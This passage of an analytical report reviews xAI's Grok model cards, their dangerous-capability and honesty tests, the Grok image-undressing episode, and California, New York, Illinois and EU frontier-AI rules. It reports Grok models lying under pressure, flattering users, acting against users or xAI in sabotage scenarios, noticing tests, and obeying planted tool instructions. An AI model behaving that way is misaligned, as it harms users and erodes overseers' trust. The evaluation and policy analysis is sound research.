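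The framework divides the risks into malicious use and loss of control. SaferAI had already noticed that xAI removed the specific capability thresholds of its February draft. xAI kept limits on behaviour. For loss of control, the framework allowed xAI to deploy a model as long as it lied on fewer than half of the questions on the MASK test. Grok 4 lied on 43%, so xAI had set the limit just above the score it published the same day. The limit also does little to prevent loss of control, because a model could be truthful in conversation and still work against its operators when acting on a computer. Nor does the limit become stricter as a model grows more capable of doing damage.

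### What the tests measure

MASK consists of 1,000 questions in which a model has some reason to lie. Testers first record the model's answer under that pressure. They then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compare the two answers:

dishonesty rate = questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it ÷ all questions

The comparison separates lying from ignorance, since a model that states a falsehood it believes is not lying. But a model whose beliefs vary between neutral questions is also not counted as lying, so a low lying rate does not always indicate honesty.

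WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that would be useful to attackers as well as to ordinary scientists. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder and more practical. Its questions are about troubleshooting lab work with viruses, which people usually learn by working in a lab. Human experts score about 22% on the test.

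CyBench is a set of 40 hacking exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. xAI gave the model tools, such as the ability to run code, and reported its "unguided" success rate, meaning the rate without hints about intermediate steps.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (humans 61%) | 87% | 87% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
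| WMDP chemistry (humans 43%) | 83% | 84% | 90% | 87% | 85% |
| WMDP cyber | 79% | 84% | 91% | 83% | 90% |
| VCT (humans 22%) | 60% | 61% | 54% | 66% | 67% |
| CyBench | 43% | 39% | 53% | – | – |
| MASK, dishonesty rate | 43% | 49% | 27% | 0.7% | 1.9% |

WMDP biology scores vary by only four percentage points across 13 months of releases. The questions had become too easy to show whether a new Grok was more dangerous than the last. VCT leaves more room for improvement, but xAI seems to have changed how it ran the test. It first scored Grok 4 at 60% on text-only questions and later at 55%, so the apparent drop from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20 is probably not a loss of ability. xAI also noted that the human baselines probably understate what a specialist can do in their own area.

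None of these biology tests is an uplift trial, so even a virology score three times that of experts does not show how much the model would help a novice. xAI acknowledged this limit, writing that a high score shows greater capability but not necessarily greater risk. OpenAI's earlier, rough comparison of GPT-4 with search engines came closer to measuring how much a model helps.

Grok 4 scored well behind the leaders on CyBench, if its score is comparable with the 73.5% that the US government measured for GPT-5 that September. Unnamed outside testers also found that Grok 4 was worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack.

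xAI had borrowed most of these tests. The reference list of its first card credits Hendrycks as a co-author of MASK, VCT and AgentHarm, a test of whether a model will carry out malicious tasks. It took a persuasion test from OpenAI, a flattery test from Anthropic, and the software for running CyBench from the UK's AI Security Institute. Some safety practice therefore did reach xAI from outside, partly through an adviser and partly because other organisations had published tests that anyone could use. Public benchmarks are cheap to adopt, whereas an uplift trial requires recruiting people and supervising them for weeks, and xAI has published none.

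### How the cards changed

The table compares five cards on the points that an outsider needs to judge the scores.

| Model | Released | Card dated | AI research tests | Safeguards off for ability tests | Outside safety testers | Numerical thresholds in card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | None | Yes | Unnamed; cyber | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None | Yes | None mentioned | None |
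| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | None | Yes | Unnamed; refusals, deception | None |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Two | Cyber yes; biology unclear | None mentioned | Mentioned, no numbers |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | Three | Yes | Unnamed; cyber. Scale AI; radiological and nuclear refusals | Mentioned, no numbers |

xAI reported most of its ability scores with safeguards removed, which is better elicitation than testing only the product on sale. The exception is biology and chemistry for Grok 4.5, where its two accounts of the tests conflict. It also never explained exactly what it removed. A company can switch off a filter or a system prompt in a moment, while refusals that it has trained into a model remain unless it trains them out again or keeps an earlier version. This became more important from Grok 4.1 onwards, when xAI relied more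 on training the model to refuse. The cards do not describe any further training to bring out dangerous abilities, so the scores are still lower bounds.

### Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out on launch day and corrected an embarrassing mistake. xAI had reported that Grok 4 answered virtually none of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. In fact, it had tested only the English ones. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% when reasoning and 5% when replying directly. Admitting the error in public was to xAI's credit, and it also shows why launch-day figures need checking by somebody else.

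The same requests succeeded less often with a jailbreak added, at 2% or below, so xAI's jailbreaks were either weak or obvious enough to make the model refuse. The new filter for dangerous biology and chemistry did worse under attack, missing 3% of direct biology requests but 20% of those that came with an attempt to manipulate it.

Grok 4.1 was also less honest than Grok 4. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced how often the model lied, but the reasoning version lied on 49% of MASK questions, barely within the framework's limit, compared with 43% for Grok 4. It was more sycophantic too, with misleading hints from the user changing its answers 19% of the time, up from 7%. xAI published these figures beside the older ones, which made the decline easy to see.

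xAI published its next card, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), on 7 April 2026, when the model was already available in the company's consumer apps. The exact delay is hard to establish because xAI's list of releases, on its *Grok Voice 3.0* page (2026), has no entry for Grok 4.20. The article *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*, on a little-known news site, dates the beta to 17 February, which would be seven weeks before the card.

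This card covers loss of control more broadly than the other four. xAI adapted Petri, an open tool from Anthropic in which one AI model builds scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. In scenarios meant to provoke sabotage, Grok 4.20 acted against the user 14% of the time and against xAI 4% of the time, both lower rates than Grok 4's. In some of these cases, the model was resisting an operator who was doing something monstrous, such as deliberately flooding a village. In 9% of the audits, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and xAI warned that the model could also have noticed without mentioning it. Outside testers examined an early version for deception and scheming, but xAI published neither their names nor their findings.

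Grok 4.20's worst results in the card were on tool use. On AgentDojo, which tests resistance to hijacking, attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4 and at most 5% for Grok 4.1. On AgentHarm, Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of malicious tasks, up from 14%. xAI wrote beneath the table of these results that its training had greatly improved resistance to attack. The table omits earlier models, though xAI included them in its other tables, so readers can see the decline only by checking the older cards.

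xAI then used the follower's argument about cyberattacks. Because Grok 4.20's CyBench score did not exceed the existing frontier, the company concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk. But a model that obeys a third of planted instructions is also a danger to its own users, whatever rival models can do.

### The two versions of the Grok 4.5 card

xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 as a coding and office-work model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two reports from around the launch noted the missing card. One was Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, on the trade site Forkast, and the other was the newsletter handyai, in *Model Drop*. The newsletter also noted that Cursor, the coding company that helped train Grok 4.5, had withdrawn the model's score on Cursor's own benchmark. Part of Cursor's codebase had accidentally ended up in the training data.

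The first version of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. xAI's list of releases dates the announcement 16 July, two days after the card, but developers could already use the model on 8 or 9 July, so the 8 July launch date is the one that matters for their safety. Ordinary users of X and the Grok apps received the model on 22 July, eight days after the card's date. The press reports that Grok 4.5 had no card were therefore accurate when they appeared, but the model did later get one.

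A longer version of the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, revised on 20 July, adds benchmarks for long programming projects, circuit design and 3D modelling, but no safety tests. It also corrects a misleading comparison on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws. The first version showed Grok 4.5 at 80.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 0% because Opus had refused every task, which readers could have mistaken for a lack of ability. The revision uses figures from Anthropic's own tests without safeguards, which put Opus at 78.1%, and adds two models that scored higher than Grok.

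xAI also changed its description of the biology tests. In the first version, it stated that it had run WMDP with the release safeguards on. In the second, it stated that it had run the biology tests without any safeguards unless otherwise noted. The WMDP scores are identical, 90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry, so xAI probably corrected the description rather than rerunning the test. But outsiders cannot be certain which account is right, and the difference determines whether the scores measure the model or the product.

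The revision also seems to contain a new mistake. It gives Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 scores of 38.4% and 40.7% on a test of online research, the same scores it gives them on a database test one page earlier. The first version put both at about 85% on the online research test, and the next model's card again gives that figure for Grok. An error in a research benchmark does little harm, but a similar error in a biology score could affect a decision about safeguards.

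The purpose of xAI's Grok 4.20 card was to assess the model's safety, but the company said the main purpose of the Grok 4.5 card was to detail the model's capabilities, so that customers would know where it was most useful. The newer card puts coding first and leaves out the alignment audit. It also leaves out AgentHarm and AgentDojo, on which Grok 4.20 had done badly, although xAI was now selling a model designed to work with tools for hours. xAI did test jailbreaks over several turns, and reported that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused.

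The dishonesty rate fell to 0.67%, from 49% for Grok 4.1, but the two figures are not directly comparable because xAI changed the grading. A false answer no longer counted as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. This may well be a fairer test, since a model asked to play a part does not deceive anyone by doing so. But without a score for an older Grok under the new rules, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the grading.

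xAI presented automated AI research, one of the three dangers that companies' safety policies most often cover, purely as a benefit. The main test consists of 29 tasks from its own engineers' work, such as finding out why a training run has gone wrong. Higher scores are better, and xAI recorded in a footnote that OpenAI's models had refused one or two of the tasks. Like Z.ai with hacking ability, xAI did not say what score would be a reason to slow down.

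### Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 and an outside test

In *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026), Forkast reported on 13 August that Grok 4.6 was the second Grok in a row to ship without a model card. However, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day of the launch. Forkast may have missed the card, or xAI may have posted it after that date. Five days later, xAI issued a revision with a list of changes, including corrected results for hacking refusals, self-harm and honesty. The list does not give the old figures, but it is a real improvement on the unannounced changes to the Grok 4.5 card.

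The safety results were mixed. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of standard jailbreaks, down from 0.73%, but its compliance rate on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Dishonesty and failures in self-harm conversations also rose, from low levels. For cyberattacks, xAI gave an unrestricted version to outside evaluators and said they had confirmed its findings, but it did not identify them. It thanked 14 partners by name, most of whom had run coding, engineering or office benchmarks. One of them, Scale AI, had tested whether the model refused dangerous radiological and nuclear requests.

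xAI also stated that Grok 4.6 fell below the safety thresholds for biology and chemistry in its framework, by then a December 2025 version. It did not print the thresholds beside the scores, so a reader of the card cannot see how close the model came.

xAI described an AI research experiment in which it asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up the software that serves Grok's answers. The model worked through 297 possible changes in five hours and proposed seven, three of which now run in the live product. Together they increased the speed of generating text by 1.5% and of reading prompts by 3.1%. The gains are small but more persuasive than a benchmark score, because the model improved a real system that xAI depends on. xAI did not discuss whether such work needs limits.

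The best outside evidence concerns biology. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested whether Grok 4.6 could tell disguised dangerous tasks from routine research. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the test includes 46 dangerous tasks that look ordinary, with the hazard hidden in mislabelled files or attached data. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which is low if either half is low:

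score = 2 × 59.2 × 64.8 ÷ (59.2 + 64.8) ≈ 61.9%

A model that refused everything would therefore score zero. No other model LatchBio tested exceeded 50% on both halves. LatchBio found that Grok mostly refused by reasoning about the purpose of the work, while other models depended on separate filters.

Even this leading model failed to refuse about two in five of the dangerous tasks. xAI had reported in its August card that Grok 4.6 recognised 100% of dangerous biology requests. The two results are compatible because xAI tested the model with queries, while LatchBio hid the danger inside the files. GLM-5.2 had shown a similar weakness in cybersecurity. LatchBio also found that the version of Grok 4.6 in service by September did significantly better than earlier ones. xAI had evidently changed the model or its safeguards without changing the name, so the August card may understate the safety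 of the September product.

Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September, built on a larger base model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* links to an official card with capability and safeguard results. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that xAI claimed record scores on LatchBio's test and on HackerBench. HackerBench is xAI's own test, so a record on it is much weaker evidence than one on LatchBio's.

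### The sexualised images

The most serious known harm from Grok in this period came from sexualized image edits, not from weapons or loss of control. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users replied to photographs of women, and in some cases children, by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly.

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days, and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate of 23,000 implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance could have moved it by a fifth in either direction. The estimate of 3 million has little sampling error but depends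 on the definition of "sexualised", which included swimwear. The group did not establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented, but even a small share would mean a very large number of victims.

On 9 January, xAI restricted image requests on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but left the feature in place. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The company announced this block within about two weeks, which suggests that the safeguard was not especially difficult to build. Virginia and Oregon sued over the images in November 2026.

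No test in the cards would have caught this. The most recent card, for Grok 4.1, was published six weeks before the episode. xAI listed child sexual abuse material among the requests its filter was meant to reject, but published the filter's error rates only for biology and chemistry. The refusal tests measured whether the model gave harmful answers to single text requests. xAI had also trained the model to refuse when a user clearly intended to break the law, while avoiding unnecessary refusals on sensitive subjects, but a user can ask to change somebody's clothes in a photograph without stating any such intention.

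Testers could have run a suitable test simply by uploading photographs of consenting adults or invented people, asking for revealing edits in everyday language, and counting how often the finished product complied. To test protections for children, they could have checked that the system blocked the request before producing any image. They would have needed to test Grok as it worked on X, because the public reply feature let strangers target anyone who posted a photograph and showed the result publicly. Tests of the language model alone do not cover the image generator or the social network around it.

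xAI's next card, for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, mentions that the model can create images through a tool called Grok Imagine, but it reports no test of those images. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards include a child-safety test, on which both models complied with 0% of requests. Both models produce only text. On 7 August 2026, xAI released a new version of Imagine, which it advertised for "precise image generation and editing".

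## Legal duties and weakened pledges, 2026

xAI dated its card for Grok 4.5 six days after developers could first use the model. Before 2026, a late card broke at most a voluntary promise. Since 1 January 2026 it may also break Californian law, because SB 53 sets a deadline for what a developer must publish about a new frontier model.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

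Most of the demanding duties fall on large developers. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it decides whether to release a model and how it uses outside assessors. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. At or before each model release, large developers must also publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part, which they can do in a system card.

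SB 53 largely lets each company decide what goes in its framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and has developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company must describe its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. The law also does not require thorough elicitation of a model's capabilities, so a developer could report a score from a model that refused most of the test, as long as the report was not materially misleading.

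SB 53 is stricter about the follower's argument that a new model adds no danger because others already offer the same help. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition excludes information that the public can already get from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot discount its model's help with a weapon on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

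Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

### New York, Illinois and the federal challenge

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the governor agreed in December 2025 to sign it if the legislature brought it closer to California's law, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must register with the state's financial regulator and help pay for its work. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

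Illinois became the third state to pass such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, is the first in the United States to require independent audits. From January 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor each year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins warns in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that few candidates will qualify, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack auditing experience or sufficient independence.

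The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law and its own framework. The Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires an assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the rules. It does not require the auditor to judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible, so a company with a weak framework could pass its audit. The public would at least have independent evidence that the company did what it promised.

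New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but dropped it after months of negotiations with heavy industry involvement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The centre adds that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology companies lobbying against the Illinois bill. Both already publish long system cards, so an audit would add less work for them than for a newcomer that had grown past the revenue threshold.

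The federal government may still override these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered excessive, including through lawsuits. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The dispute was still open in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC opposed each federal attempt. Trump also created a federal review process for new frontier models by executive order in June 2026, but it is voluntary.

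### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it sets no revenue threshold. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

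The Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security explains how to meet these duties and is more specific than SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, includes state-of-the-art elicitation, at least one risk tier beyond the company's current models, and an estimate of when the company will reach that tier. A company assesses its most capable models before release and, with some exceptions, at least every six months afterwards. It also gives independent evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards.

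The Code relaxes some requirements based on what other companies have released. In METR's template, a company can skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. Strong protection against theft of the weights applies only to models at least as capable as a model anyone can download, since a thief gains little from stealing a weaker one. These exceptions save effort where the comparison is sound, but the first works only if the reference model is safe.

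Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Google signed all three chapters of the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said the rest of the Code was harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were not among the signatories announced that August. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act if it offers its models in the EU, but it has to find another way to show that it complies.

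### A young lab with a large model and little revenue

Consider a two-year-old lab that raises enough from investors to train a frontier-scale model but had only $40 million in revenue in 2026. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing needed for the main training run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × words or word fragments in the training data

With 300 billion active parameters and 50 trillion fragments, this gives 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the American threshold. Reinforcement learning then adds 2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The lab is now a frontier developer, but not a large one. If it releases the model in March 2027, these state duties apply:

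| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | Applies to this lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic report with contact details, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Yes |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, where the law has it |
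| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | No |
| Published results of risk assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Registration with a state agency | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Civil penalties for breaking the safety and reporting rules | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million | No |

California requires a small lab to tell the public which languages its model supports, but not whether the model can help make a pathogen. The duties that do apply to small labs are hard to enforce because the state's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The whistleblower rule has some force against a small company because staff responsible for the risk of serious incidents can sue over retaliation.

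Even if the lab grew quickly and earned $900 million in 2027, it would become a large developer only in January 2028, because the laws define that status by the previous calendar year's revenue. Until then, it could release several models without publishing a risk assessment.

In the EU, the same lab's model would exceed the systemic-risk threshold elevenfold, and the lab would have to complete a full assessment before offering it there. Three per cent of the lab's revenue would be only $1.2 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million. That threatens a young company far more than anything in the state laws.

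The American revenue threshold spares young companies paperwork, and many startups will never train a dangerous model. But a model's ability to cause harm does not depend on its developer's sales, and a lab that spends hundreds of millions on training could also afford a safety report. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

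The computing threshold also leaves out labs that catch up using less computing. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and shares its base model with R1, on 14.8 trillion word fragments. By the rule of thumb, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. SB 53 would not have required even the basic report for a model of this size. Its definition also does not mention the computing behind a stronger model whose outputs a developer used for distillation. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

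xAI cannot rely on the revenue exemption. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so SpaceX's sales of rocket launches and satellite internet count towards the $500 million.

### xAI's framework under SB 53

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, states that it complies with the law. It adopts the statutory definition of catastrophic risk and touches on topics from the law's list, such as industry standards, internal use and the security of model weights. Some get very little space. Its account of how xAI reviews catastrophic risks from internal use, for example, is a single sentence.

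xAI's framework sets two numerical limits. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie on fewer than half of the MASK questions, the same limit as in the August framework. Both limits apply to a model's behavior, whereas SB 53 requires a company to explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities. xAI lists four capability tests, including the virology and hacking tests in its model cards, but gives no score that would trigger stronger safeguards. It had dropped its capability thresholds in August and did not restore them when the law took effect.

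xAI assigns "risk owners" to reduce the risks it has identified and to audit whether the company follows its framework. It names no officer or committee with the power to block a release. Staff can report breaches anonymously, as SB 53 requires for large developers.

xAI's responses to a serious problem are almost entirely optional. If it learns of an imminent threat, it "may" notify the police, cut off the users involved or temporarily shut down the system. It also reserves the option to release a model if the expected benefits outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. This wording would do little to raise the low mark for safeguards that SaferAI had given xAI's August framework. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

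The framework also presents Grok's public presence on X as a safeguard, because xAI can watch the conversations and respond quickly. While xAI was finishing this text, users on X were getting Grok to undress people in photographs.

SB 53 makes the firm parts of a framework enforceable. If xAI released a model that lied on 60% of the MASK questions, it would break its own rule and could face a penalty. It would also have to justify raising the limit publicly, whereas in 2025 it could drop its draft thresholds without explanation. But the law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a company that promises to shut down a dangerous system risks a penalty if it hesitates, and it can avoid almost all of that risk by saying only that it may shut the system down.

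### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral, which is based in the EU, has made more promises than most newcomers. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and the EU's Code a year later. But it still had no published safety framework on 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence.

In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quoted Mistral's response, which said that the institute's approach penalises open-source developers. Mistral argued that because its models have open weights, the businesses that use them decide how to train and deploy them and can add the safety controls they need. It also said that a few companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models under independent scrutiny are the check on that power. The response, as quoted, does not mention a framework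 or a date for one.

Mistral has made much the same argument since 2023. Its point about concentrated power deserves an answer, but releasing open weights does not prevent a developer from publishing a framework. G42, Meta and Nvidia have all released open models, and all three had published frameworks by March 2025. A business that wants to choose its own controls also needs to know what the model can do without them, and a framework commits the developer to gathering that kind of information.

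Mistral may still be complying with European law. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it covers a Mistral model only if that model exceeds the threshold. Signatories with such models must give their frameworks to the AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only where necessary. Mistral could therefore have submitted a framework that the public has never seen, which would not meet its promise at Seoul to publish one.

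SB 53's strict publication rule applies only to companies that pass both the computing and the revenue thresholds. This limits how much the law helps outsiders learn about Mistral, because a European company that has not passed both can decline to publish a framework in California as well.

### Enforcement against newcomers

The known enforcement actions against newcomers concern other laws. On 16 January 2026, California ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The office cited violations of criminal and civil law. A month later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the investigation was continuing and that he was building a programme to oversee AI companies (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*,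 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued over the images in November.

SB 53 would have helped little in this case because its safety rules concern mass casualties and billion-dollar losses. Even millions of abusive images fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. Older laws on sexual images and consumer protection therefore governed the most serious known harm from a newcomer's model.

The late cards for Grok are a better test of SB 53 itself. xAI published its card for Grok 4.1 on launch day, before the law took effect, but released those for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 after people could already use the models, so the law brought no clear improvement at first. The delays may not have broken the law, because a developer can publish the required information in another document, and access given mainly for testing does not count as deployment. But if xAI published nothing else in time and the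 models exceeded the computing threshold, it missed the deadline. No penalty for either delay had become public by early December.

xAI has also challenged a neighbouring law in court. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and xAI sued to block it on the grounds that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the requirement modest and notes that the state had not yet enforced it. xAI nevertheless published a summary at the end of its December framework, naming broad categories such as public internet data and data from users. The summary reveals little, but xAI published it while contesting the law, which suggests that legal duties can produce disclosure from a reluctant company, if only at the minimum level.

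Incumbents have also faced legal scrutiny. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Prosecutors may consider incumbents more urgent targets because incumbents' most capable models can do more damage during testing.

### Pledges that depend on competitors

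As the law made some commitments enforceable, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this moving the goalposts. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might have judged the changes less harshly.

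In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It withdrew that unilateral promise in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It still commits to delaying development if it leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

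In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

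Google DeepMind's adoption of the measures in its framework depends partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The company reasons that such measures protect society only if all developers adopt them. Meta's "uniquely enable" test also depends on what competitors have released.

Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each proposal requires several well-resourced companies, including American and Chinese ones, to stop together under terms they can verify. None of the companies committed to stopping first, and the proposals do not define what would start or end a pause.

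### Can a careless newcomer lower everyone's standards?

Newcomers can have more influence under OpenAI's condition than under Anthropic's. Anthropic is worried about losing the lead, so the conduct of OpenAI and Google matters far more to it than that of a company a year behind, such as Mistral. OpenAI's condition is about misuse, so a follower can matter a great deal, because one openly available model may give attackers what OpenAI is trying to withhold.

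Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse an incumbent's model and its safeguards stop 95% of them, so 50 succeed. A newcomer then releases an equally capable open model without effective safeguards. All 1,000 can now use that model, so the incumbent adds little harm if it relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 80%. But if the newcomer's model is somewhat weaker, and 200 of the attackers need abilities that only the incumbent's model has, the same change would raise successes among those 200 from 10 to 40. The incumbent's argument for relaxing its safeguards is therefore sound only if the newcomer has caught up on the dangerous ability in question.

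Most open models have trailed the closed frontier by several months, so they should rarely meet OpenAI's condition. GLM-5.3 came closer to meeting it by nearly matching Mythos Preview at building exploits, though not in every cyber skill. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biological danger offers some further protection, but the company could still decide that weaker safeguards are enough.

There is little sign so far that newcomers have led incumbents to weaken their safeguards. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to defenders in April 2026, two months after it withdrew its pause pledge. When GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI still required organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. The pledges that weakened were mainly about stopping development, where the pressure comes from other leading companies. OpenAI added its condition three months after DeepSeek released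 R1, but it was also competing with Google and Anthropic at the time, so the date does not show which competitor it had in mind.

The leading companies may influence newcomers more than newcomers influence them. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the EU's Code calls for frameworks that go beyond best practice. If the leading companies stop promising to pause, a newcomer that never made that promise no longer departs from the consensus. xAI cites best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all four companies that weakened their pledges.

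## Newcomers and incumbents compared in 2026

The documents described so far date from different times, so they give only a rough idea of how far the newcomers trail the incumbents at any one moment. The broadest comparison on a single date is the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in which seven reviewers grade nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are incumbents, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are newcomers founded in 2023, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are older Chinese developers. Moonshot and MiniMax are not in the index.

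### How the reviewers grade

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether a company runs uplift trials and whether it pays outsiders who report flaws. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, and from a 35-question survey that the staff sent to the companies in April.

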